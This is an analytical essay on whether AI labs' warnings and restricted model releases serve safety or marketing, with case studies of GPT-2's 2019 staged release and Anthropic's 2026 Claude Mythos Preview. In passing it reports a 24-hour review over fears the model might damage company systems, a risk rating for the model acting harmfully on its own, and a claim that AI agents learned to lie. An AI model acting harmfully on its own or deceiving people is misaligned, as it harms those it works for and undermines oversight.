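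A lab can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it has too few computers to serve everyone and announces that, given the model's power, it will start with a few partners. Readers will conclude that the lab is limiting access because the model is dangerous. The lab is responsible for that mistake if it foresaw the misreading and could have prevented it by adding a sentence about the shortage.

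A restriction can create a similar impression by itself. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, an April 2026 column from the law firm Paul, Weiss, dismissed earlier talk of "AI hype" and called the arrival of a model too powerful for public release "itself a sufficient reason" to dismiss it. But the restriction showed only that Anthropic had judged the model too powerful, or said it had. Anthropic isn't responsible for everything columnists write, but a lab that sees people drawing a conclusion it knows to be wrong ought to correct them.

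Omissions are harder to catch. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) lists "omitted limitations" as a type of AI washing, or misrepresentation of a company's AI, and gives the example of a company that doesn't disclose that people review its system's outputs by hand. Similarly, a lab might report that its hacking model found 100 real flaws but leave out the 900 false reports that its experts had to weed out. An attacker without such experts would get much less from the model than the reported result suggests. When only a few partners can run the model, few people can discover the false reports.

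Some omissions are proper, such as the details of a working attack, provided the lab says that it has left them out.

### Who profits and who goes first

A lab that judges its own model has a conflict of interest even if it behaves well. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists four ways technology companies can gain from talk of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival): it makes their products seem powerful, gives them influence over regulation, draws attention away from copyright and surveillance, and encourages investment. Mint's *AI doomsaying* argues that AI leaders are now focused on selling all the shares in their upcoming public offerings. The column relies on a theory of persuasion rather than evidence about any company's decisions, so it identifies a possible motive but doesn't show that the labs acted on it.

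Fear of regulators can counter the temptation to exaggerate, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. The labs' critics have interests too. The same 2023 paper says that talk of existential risk benefits media companies. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, has criticised Anthropic for marketing through fear, according to Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*.

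The lab also decides who gets a head start. Toh and Jain think the main question is whether everyone should have equal access to every system, however capable, and that the usual argument over open and closed models misses it. They propose three tiers, called AI for Learning, AI for Exploration and Full-Scale Frontier AI, with tighter access as systems become more capable and autonomous and their uses more consequential. These tiers help a lab decide which models to restrict, but the lab still has to decide which hospital, bank or software company to protect first.

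Giving large companies access is defensible because so many people depend on their software. But these companies are also among a lab's best customers, and they compete with firms that the lab leaves out. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, Howard (2019) objected in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that small organisations would lose access while the most serious attackers could afford to build their own copy. He thought disinformation was easier to resist if the whole community under attack had the tools.

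A lab would select applicants more fairly if it published its criteria, ranked them by how many people depend on their software instead of how much they spend, and paid for access where volunteers maintain the code. Some people would still be exposed for longer than others, which the lab can justify only if the early group uses the time to make repairs that benefit everyone.

### The duty to warn and the cost of false alarms

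Howard compared the sudden release of a dangerous model to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. In computer security, people who find a flaw are supposed to help others prepare before they publish the details. He was unsure that he wanted to promote a norm that zero-day threats are acceptable in AI. By this reasoning, a lab that knows of a serious danger has a duty to warn others who don't know of it and could do something about it.

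The duty is mainly to the people who can act, such as software makers, hospitals and governments. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says a "slick video" accompanied Anthropic's warning about Mythos. The duty doesn't require such a video, though publicity may reach people the lab doesn't know to contact. Publicity also risks helping rivals and attackers, who learn from an announcement that something can be done. Howard argued that showing this is often the hard step in technology.

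Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports that technology leaders have defended their warnings as descriptions of an inevitable future. But the labs are building that future. Warning people may be enough for a bystander who discovers a danger, but a company that created the danger also has to contain it, and perhaps should not have created it.

False alarms harm people who had no part in raising them. Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on emergency security after a warning, which prevents a $5 million loss if the warning is true. The spending is worthwhile if more than one warning in five is true, so if half are true, the hospital should act on every one. But if labs add so many false alarms that only one in ten is true, the hospital should ignore them all, which leaves its patients unprotected when a warning is true.

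The Straits Times' column discounted the Mythos warning by recalling that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous for general release, later released it anyway, and "nothing happened". According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous between GPT-2 and Mythos, so GPT-2 was the only precedent, and one case can't establish how often such warnings are false. A warning can also be reasonable even if the danger never appears. If a lab correctly puts the chance of serious harm at 10%, there will be no serious harm nine times out of ten. Labs could protect the value of later warnings by stating how sure they are and reporting afterwards whether they were right.

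### Criti-hype and safetywashing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, explains it as criticism of a technology that depends on the hype around it and adds to that hype. Sharma's example is a US senator who worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents with great accuracy. Sharma considers emotion recognition impossible, but the senator's worry might still lead to a ban on the software at protests. Employers could then still use it to reject applicants, and its makers could cite the ban as evidence that it works. Sharma contrasts such "wishful worries" with the "actual agonies" that faulty systems already cause.

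The term "criti-hype" was originally a complaint about critics, who may have nothing to sell. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for instance, told an audience at Davos that AI agents had learned to lie. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". A lab that warns about its own product is both critic and seller. The linguist Emily Bender sees "unsubstantiated claims of power" in such warnings, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The philosopher Shannon Vallor says, in Dnes.bg's account, that if the danger seems almost supernatural, the public feels powerless and turns to the companies for protection.

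The criti-hype argument is strongest when the technology doesn't work. Journalists and legislators who debate how to control an ability have already accepted that it exists, so nobody checks. The seller gains a reputation for power, and the resulting rules address the wrong problem. If a model really can break into hospital computers, the worry is not wishful, and a test would confirm the ability. The argument is therefore a good reason to test a capability before debating what to do about it, but it can't show that a particular warning is false. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no support among ordinary readers for the claim that such warnings distract people from present harms.

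The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the labs' warnings to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the former IBM engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s to denounce aggressive marketing. The comparison is loose because the tactic usually makes customers afraid of a competitor's product, while a lab that warns about its own model gives some customers a reason to hesitate. Fear could still help the lab sell access, for example to a bank that believed attackers would soon have similar tools and wanted to defend itself.

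Safetywashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means presenting a product or piece of research as doing more for safety than it does. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply the term to research and ask whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety or just general improvements in ability. A lab that restricts a model's release could be accused of safetywashing if it described a shortage of computers or an exclusive sales deal as a safety measure. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, discuss the related idea of ethics-washing, in which ethics helps a company's reputation without limiting what the company does.

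Critics sometimes accuse a lab of exaggerating both the danger and its own care in the same announcement. The two charges have different remedies, because the restriction may be unnecessary if the lab has exaggerated the danger but too weak if it has exaggerated its care.

### Why a profitable warning can still be right

The labs' main defence is that silence would be worse. A lab that found its model could break into hospitals and sold it without warning anyone would give attackers a head start. One that kept both the model and the discovery secret would leave hospitals unprepared when another lab built a similar model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. One described such internal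 use as a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

This defence justifies telling people about a danger but not exaggerating it. A lab that could have issued an accurate warning can't excuse a misleading one by arguing that it was better than saying nothing.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false either, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists wrong. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks can be real and that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He adds that such warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". By that definition even a sincere warning counts as selling, so we can't infer the lab's reasons from the label. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published two opposing essays whose claims could both be right. The technology critic Paris Marx argued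 in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) that doom stories impress investors, and the AI researcher Nate Soares argued in the other essay that the threat is real.

Criticism is more useful when it addresses the claim itself. *Against credulous AI hype*, for example, disputes a commentator's argument that a model able to find unknown software flaws would be hard to restrain because the restraints are software too. It argues that people with better tools for finding flaws should be better at restraining new models. This may be wrong, since it depends on whether people repair the flaws before a model exploits them, but readers can assess it without knowing anyone's motives.

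### Seven tests

False accusations also do harm. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) presents software for spotting companies that misrepresent their AI, and warns that wrongly flagging an innovative young firm could make it harder for the firm to raise money. The paper recommends using the results to choose cases for expert review, not to trigger enforcement automatically. It also withholds its exact thresholds so that companies can't adjust their behaviour to pass.

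The seven tests below are public, so labs can adjust to them. A pass counts for more when an insincere lab would find it harder to achieve. The second and sixth tests help establish whether the danger is real, the third helps establish whether the restriction reduces it, and the others mainly help establish why the lab chose to restrict. Adding up the passes into a single score would mix these questions together.

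| Test | What a safety motive predicts | What a marketing motive predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lab wrote the threshold before it had the result | It restricts models that cross the line and releases those that don't | It finds a reason to restrict when it has a model to announce |
| 2. The claim is specific enough to refute | Details that defenders can use, shared privately where necessary | Superlatives, and harms that "could" follow |
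| 3. The restriction fits the named threat | Limits on dangerous uses and users, which the lab relaxes once others offer the same ability | Limits that suit the sales plan, even after rivals catch up |
| 4. The lab bears a cost that no other motive explains | Sacrifices that make sense only if the danger is real | Sacrifices that also save computing capacity, protect secrets or buy publicity |
| 5. The lab states when the restriction will end, and keeps to that | An end that depends on the danger, such as repairs to affected software | No stated end, or one that follows sales and rivals' launches |
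| 6. Outsiders can test the model and publish adverse results | Access for sceptics, including those who expect an ordinary model | Access for partners who are likely to praise it |
| 7. Customers, investors and regulators hear the same account | The same dangers and limitations, in different detail | Power for investors, reliability for customers and control for regulators |

### Rules and claims that could have gone the other way

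A lab that writes its threshold after seeing a new model's results can set it to match them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding that the number of companies publishing safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, so outsiders can apply the first test to more companies than before.

A lab could pass this test insincerely by writing a threshold so low or vague that any new model would cross it. It could also write many thresholds and wait for a model to cross one. Suppose a framework has ten, and measurement error gives a harmless model a 10% chance of appearing to cross each. If the errors are independent, the model has a 65% chance of appearing to cross at least one, and the lab can build its announcement around that one. A threshold is more convincing if the lab's earlier models fell short of it and the lab said so. An honest lab can also fail this test if its model turns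 out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw.

An example for the second test is an Anthropic employee's estimate, reported by Mint, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Even if humanity survives, the estimate could have been right. It may be sensible, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. A single fair trial could count against a more specific claim, such as "The model can find and exploit a new flaw in the current version of this browser within a day, for under $1,000." Defenders also need this kind of detail, so a lab that wants to protect them has its own reason to supply it.

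A lab could pass this test insincerely by being precise about something that matters little. A benchmark score to one decimal place is easy to refute, but it may be almost useless for judging what a criminal could do. Ren and colleagues' doubts about safety benchmarks apply equally to benchmarks of danger.

### The fit, cost and end of a restriction

Howard's 2019 article shows how an outsider can apply the third test, by estimating what it would cost someone else to build GPT-2. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, and ten such servers could train the model in a month for roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A restriction that can be overcome for that much will stop a small organisation but not a foreign government, which he thought most likely to abuse the model. He still saw some value in a delay of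 a couple of months, and he reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

The type of safeguard also matters. If a lab publishes the weights and relies on safety training to stop criminals, its restriction doesn't fit the threat, because users can cheaply undo that training.

A lab can make a restriction it already wanted look like a safety measure by choosing a threat that fits it. For instance, a lab that plans to sell only to the largest companies can warn about attacks on critical infrastructure, much of which those companies run. Outsiders should then ask whether the lab turns away large customers with no infrastructure to protect and admits small organisations that maintain important code.

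Withholding a model is rarely enough to pass the fourth test, because labs have several reasons besides safety to do it. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views* suggested that keeping a model internal could speed up a lab's own research. One expected labs to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper models trained from them, because selling the largest ones would be uneconomical and expose them to distillation. A lab would make a more convincing sacrifice if it also stopped using the model internally, or if it refused a profitable customer who failed the vetting.

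As with other costly signals, the cost must be more than a lab with a harmless model would be willing to pay. Labs can exaggerate this cost. Free usage worth $10 million at list price may cost the lab only $2 million to provide, and a company might gladly spend that on publicity. The strongest evidence would be a sacrifice that the lab never advertised and that outsiders learned about from someone else, such as a customer it refused. But a lab that fails this test may still have acted out of caution, because the safer decision is sometimes also the more profitable one.

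The fifth test is whether the lab has stated when the restriction will end, so that outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised. A condition is better than a date, because a lab that promises general release on 1 March and finds a new danger in February has to either break its promise or release the model despite the danger. It can avoid this by promising release once the makers of the affected software have repaired 95% of the serious flaws, and it can also publish progress towards that target.

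An insincere lab could choose a condition for ending a restriction that only it can judge, such as "when our safeguards are ready", and declare it met on the day it had already planned to start selling. A condition that someone else can verify is much harder to abuse. A lab that ends a restriction early because a rival has launched a similar model also deserves scrutiny. The decision might be commercial panic, but it might also be reasonable, since a restriction achieves less once attackers can use the rival's model.

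### What outsiders may publish and what each audience hears

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, many researchers complained that this made the work harder to replicate and verify, according to CSET. The sixth test is whether a lab has given at least some outsiders a way to replicate and verify its work. A lab with a safety motive should want them to find its mistakes, because an underestimated danger could hurt people.

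A lab's motive determines which test results would hurt it. If outsiders find that the safeguards fail, the lab looks careless, but its model still looks as powerful as advertised. A lab that mainly wants publicity has more to fear from a finding that its model is no better at hacking than one already on sale. It could invite experts to look for dangers, let them publish everything, and still avoid that finding. To prevent this, evaluators need permission to compare the model with its rivals and to report if it is ordinary, as well as enough time and requests to do the work properly. With only a week and few requests, they may find little evidence either way, and the lab can still announce that independent experts have tested its model.

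For the seventh test, outsiders can compare a lab's sales material, financial documents and submissions to governments. Wilfley and colleagues made a similar comparison for two of OpenAI's audiences. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8%) used a form of the word "ethics", compared with 31 of the 180 research publications they reviewed (17.2%). On the website, mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. These are raw counts, so part of the rise may reflect a larger volume of text. Using different vocabulary for readers with different interests isn't a contradiction, but a lab would contradict itself if it told investors that its model could replace security experts and told regulators that the same model needed an expert to guide every attack.

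A lab sometimes has legitimate reasons to tell different audiences different things. It might describe an unfixed flaw to a government but not to its customers, and its lawyers may insist on gloomier language in a financial document than in an advertisement. The easiest way to cheat on this test is to tell every audience the same vague or exaggerated story.

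## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared misuses as fake news, impersonation, and the mass production of abuse, spam and phishing messages.

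OpenAI was fairly frank about the model's limits. It reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) and later accounts applied to GPT-2.

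OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, with code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. Most researchers could therefore study the method and a weak version, but could not try the model that had caused the alarm.

Some journalists could test the full model. Wired did, according to the World Economic Forum (2019), but other outlets relied on examples from OpenAI, such as the fake report that Fortune (2019) printed about the theft of nuclear material from a train in Cincinnati. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had hand-picked the samples in its announcement. Lowe, in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, credited OpenAI with also publishing hundreds of unselected samples and stating how many attempts each featured sample had taken, which he had rarely seen in other papers. These disclosures gave readers a fair idea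 of the typical quality, but they couldn't replace testing the model with one's own prompts. OpenAI started badly on the sixth test above, outside scrutiny, because it gave early access to people who could publicise the model before most of those who could best assess it.

### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months. In May, it announced that it would release GPT-2 in stages. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes the February release as the first stage of that process.

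| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model | Why OpenAI thought the step acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for producing text | The model was much smaller than the full version |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector | Many others could already train a similar model |
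| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models | It had found useful applications and little sign of misuse |
| November | 1,558 million | A better detector, the final report | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

OpenAI's early posts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but these are the same models.

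Between stages, OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger versions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the standard agreement barred commercial use and required an update every four weeks. Partners also had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds, so on paper it could not have suppressed a finding that GPT-2 was ordinary. METR accepted a broader veto when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. But the GPT-2 agreement limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited, which might have deterred a cautious university.

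### What the monitoring and experiments found

OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was writing the software to do it. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk to media attention after the launch, so the publicity around the warning may have interested a few would-be abusers. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but said OpenAI was poorly equipped to track state-sponsored groups.

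Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell used GPT-2 to continue real New York Times articles and asked people whether the results were credible. At first, a person picked the best outputs, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. In the August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

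Kreps and McCain then automated the process and tested more outputs. The average credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI reasoned that moving from the 774-million version to the full model added little risk. But the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, so someone who picked the best of twenty would gain more than the difference in averages. Many readers in the experiment noticed errors or missing sources but still rated a story as credible because it seemed plausible.

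Text written by GPT-2 was hard to detect reliably. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and by November its best detector had reached about 95%. Suppose that one post in 100 is machine-written and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of each kind. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. Someone trying to avoid detection could also retrain the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

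The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts per hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion.

Most of these results supported OpenAI's original worry. It went ahead largely because it had not observed misuse, the average gain in credibility was small, and other groups already had similar capabilities. Larger language models had come out by November, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release as an example for other developers. The decision fits the third test, because others now offered the same ability. OpenAI did worse on the first test, because it named several factors that would influence its decision but no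 threshold for withholding or releasing a model.

### Two students re-create the model

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. *OpenGPT-2* estimates that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. Howard had given the same estimate in February for a month of training.

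The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. To rebuild the training data, they followed OpenAI in collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model's scores were close to GPT-2's on most of the standard datasets they tried. They said they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about details of the work, without success.

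A public copy of the full model thus appeared after about six months, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would release a replica in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Leahy's *Addendum* says that he trained his model for only around a week, though a model of the same size as GPT-2 need not be as good.

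For part of those six months, the restriction depended on other groups choosing not to publish a copy. In February OpenAI had claimed only that its strategy would at first limit how many organisations could publish one, and would give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI's publications also shortened the delay. The students used its description of the training data and a text-encoding tool released with the small model. Withholding these might have slowed the students, but it would also have left outsiders with less evidence for the warning. Falling costs would later have made GPT-2 easier to reproduce anyway. By May 2024 anyone could train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

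### The charge of hype

Many language researchers were irritated. As Howard summarised their view, GPT-2 was nothing special, and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the news. The model was mainly a larger version of one that the same team had published months earlier. Lowe, a doctoral student who had been an intern at OpenAI, explained that the alleged tactic would work because newspapers like stories about dangerous AI, a withheld model makes for a better story, and a non-profit can turn attention into donations. He admitted that nobody could rule this out. He believed that OpenAI cared about the social effects of its research because he knew many of the people there, but this gives people who don't know them little reason to agree.

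A larger version of a familiar design can do new things, though the researchers were right that GPT-2 contained no great technical novelty. Lowe compared GPT-2, which was writing whole stories, with his own dialogue system, whose output he had searched in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context.

GPT-2's advance also looked larger on some measures than on others. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict a word that depends on a long passage. GPT-2 got 63% right, a modest gain over the previous record of 59%, while people get more than 95%. On the same test, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the right words) was 8.6, against a previous best of 99. In *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman used the perplexity figures to argue that GPT-2 was a substantial improvement.

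People who worked on AI policy mostly favoured the staged release, according to CSET. They welcomed an attempt to develop rules for publishing research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Biologists and computer security researchers had debated such rules for years. Zelikman likewise thought it better to practise on a case with limited consequences than to wait for a more dangerous one.

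He nearly conceded the critics' point when he suggested, under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", that refusing to release a model at all made a stronger impression than delaying it until better laws were in place. At least one of OpenAI's defenders, then, saw publicity as part of the purpose. That is different from promoting a product, and OpenAI did not yet have one to sell. It might still have gained donations and reputation, so the restriction was not much of a costly signal.

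Both camps could be right, since a fairly harmless model can still be a good occasion to practise caution. But this works only if the public knows that it is practice. OpenAI described its decision as an experiment, while many readers remembered it as a warning of danger. In 2026 a newspaper columnist cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the warning about Claude Mythos Preview.

### Judging the caution afterwards

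The lack of visible harm is evidence against the danger, but its strength depends on how likely anyone was to notice the harm. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody is misusing GPT-2 on a large scale. If OpenAI's monitoring would have noticed such misuse 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would have noticed only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. The 90% detection rate may be more realistic for amateurs on public forums, and the 30% rate for an intelligence agency.

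If nobody misuses a model while a lab withholds it, the model may have been harmless or the restriction may have worked. The period after November 2019 is a fairer test because anyone could then download the full version of GPT-2. No widely known disaster followed, which counts against GPT-2 having been an immediate and serious threat. But detectors such as OpenAI's were unreliable, so a good deal of machine-written propaganda could have circulated without anyone tracing it to GPT-2.

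OpenAI was also partly concerned about later models. At the launch, its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation if it matured, which he thought would take "one or two years". By 2024 he had moved to Anthropic and written a retrospective on the decision. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his reflection that a person may be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right.

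A fair judgement of the staged release has to use what OpenAI knew in February 2019. It did not know whether other labs would soon publish similar models, and it had not yet studied misuse closely. It could end a delay at any time but could never recall the weights once released, which favoured waiting for a few months. The delay also kept hobbyists and small companies from building on the model, which Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI and supported the decision, regretted. Those involved have continued to argue about the release. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company in 2025 of "rewriting history" in a new account of the launch.

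### Paid access from GPT-3 onward

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, and kept the weights private. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) repeated the reasons it had given at the time. Sales would help pay for its research, including its work on safety, and an API would let it restrict access if a use turned out to be harmful. The safety reason had some merit, since OpenAI later worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But both reasons supported the same policy, which made the lab's motive harder to infer. OpenAI had no sales to protect when it released the full GPT-2 model after nine months, whereas publishing GPT-3's weights would have let customers run the model without paying OpenAI. The company therefore had a commercial reason to keep them private even if the model proved safe.

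## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had far more to sell than OpenAI did at the time of GPT-2. Businesses and consumers already paid for its other Claude models, and it filed confidentially for a share listing within two months. Warning about the new model could help sell the older ones, but restricting it could cost Anthropic revenue.

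Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour because it feared the model might damage company systems, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. News of the model leaked in March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

The leak weakens the charge that Anthropic made the announcement only for publicity. Once outsiders knew about the model, the company would have seemed to be hiding something if it had stayed silent. But Anthropic still chose the date, the partners and how alarming to make the announcement.

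Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned wide access for February and then waited four months, which fits these dates only loosely. Staff first used the model on 24 February, so it was hardly ready for the public that month. But the length of the delay is about right, since a public version came out on 9 June, three and a half months after internal use began.

### A decision outside the safety framework

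In the system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction "largely" to the model's skill in cybersecurity. During tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill can be used to repair or attack software, so Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The word "largely" allows for other reasons, but Anthropic gave none in that passage.

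Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its safety framework. Under that policy, it had assessed known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, harmful behaviour by the model itself, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It covered hacking in a separate chapter.

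The release therefore fails the first test, which requires a threshold written in advance. Anthropic decided to restrict the model after seeing what it could do. The footnote counts slightly in the company's favour, because claiming that a written rule required the restriction would have sounded more official, and few readers would have checked. But without such a rule, nothing written in advance determined when the restriction should end.

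Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy use of the model inside the company for coding and generating data, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It rates the risk that the model would act harmfully on its own as very low, but higher than for earlier models. This internal use is consistent with the stated reason for the restriction, which concerned attackers outside the company. However, it means Anthropic gave up some sales but kept the benefit to its own engineers.

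### Project Glasswing and its terms

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many were in industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water and healthcare. Some suppliers of essential services therefore waited eight weeks longer than the largest technology companies and a bank. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. That is a better reason for choosing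 a partner than how much it spends, though outsiders cannot check the estimate. The company also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually, far more than the roughly 200 partners in the expanded programme.

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source software organisations. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. By 2 June it had published a count of the serious flaws partners had found, so it kept at least part of that promise early.

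Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, Anthropic priced the model's successors at $10 and $50. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. That implies Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best model on general sale. Scanning a large program might mean reading 200 million tokens and writing 10 million, which would cost $6,250 with Mythos Preview and $1,250 with Opus 4.8.

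| Model | Who could use it | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners | $25 and $125, after the credits |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners | $10 and $50 |
| Fable 5, June | Everyone, with safeguards | $10 and $50 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organisations that apply | From $8 and $40 |

The later prices also affect what the credits were worth. Anthropic told partners that they would find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. At the June price, usage that had cost $100 million in April would have cost $40 million. Mythos Preview may have been more expensive to run, so the price cut doesn't prove that Anthropic had inflated the first figure. But Anthropic set the price that determined the credits' stated value. The donations were much smaller, at $4 million, but their cost to Anthropic is certain.

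### From missing safeguards to a public release

In April Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. This condition for ending the restriction depended on the danger, as the fifth test requires, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the safeguards met it.

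On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it said its safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5 to the public. Axios noted how quickly the company's position had changed. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the guardrails, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

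Anthropic's work on the safeguards must already have been well advanced on 2 June. It later said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch, and that testers had attacked them for thousands of hours in the preceding weeks. Perhaps Anthropic didn't count a safeguard as developed until the tests were complete, or didn't want to reveal its launch date. Either way, readers of the June announcement would have expected the restriction to last much longer than it did.

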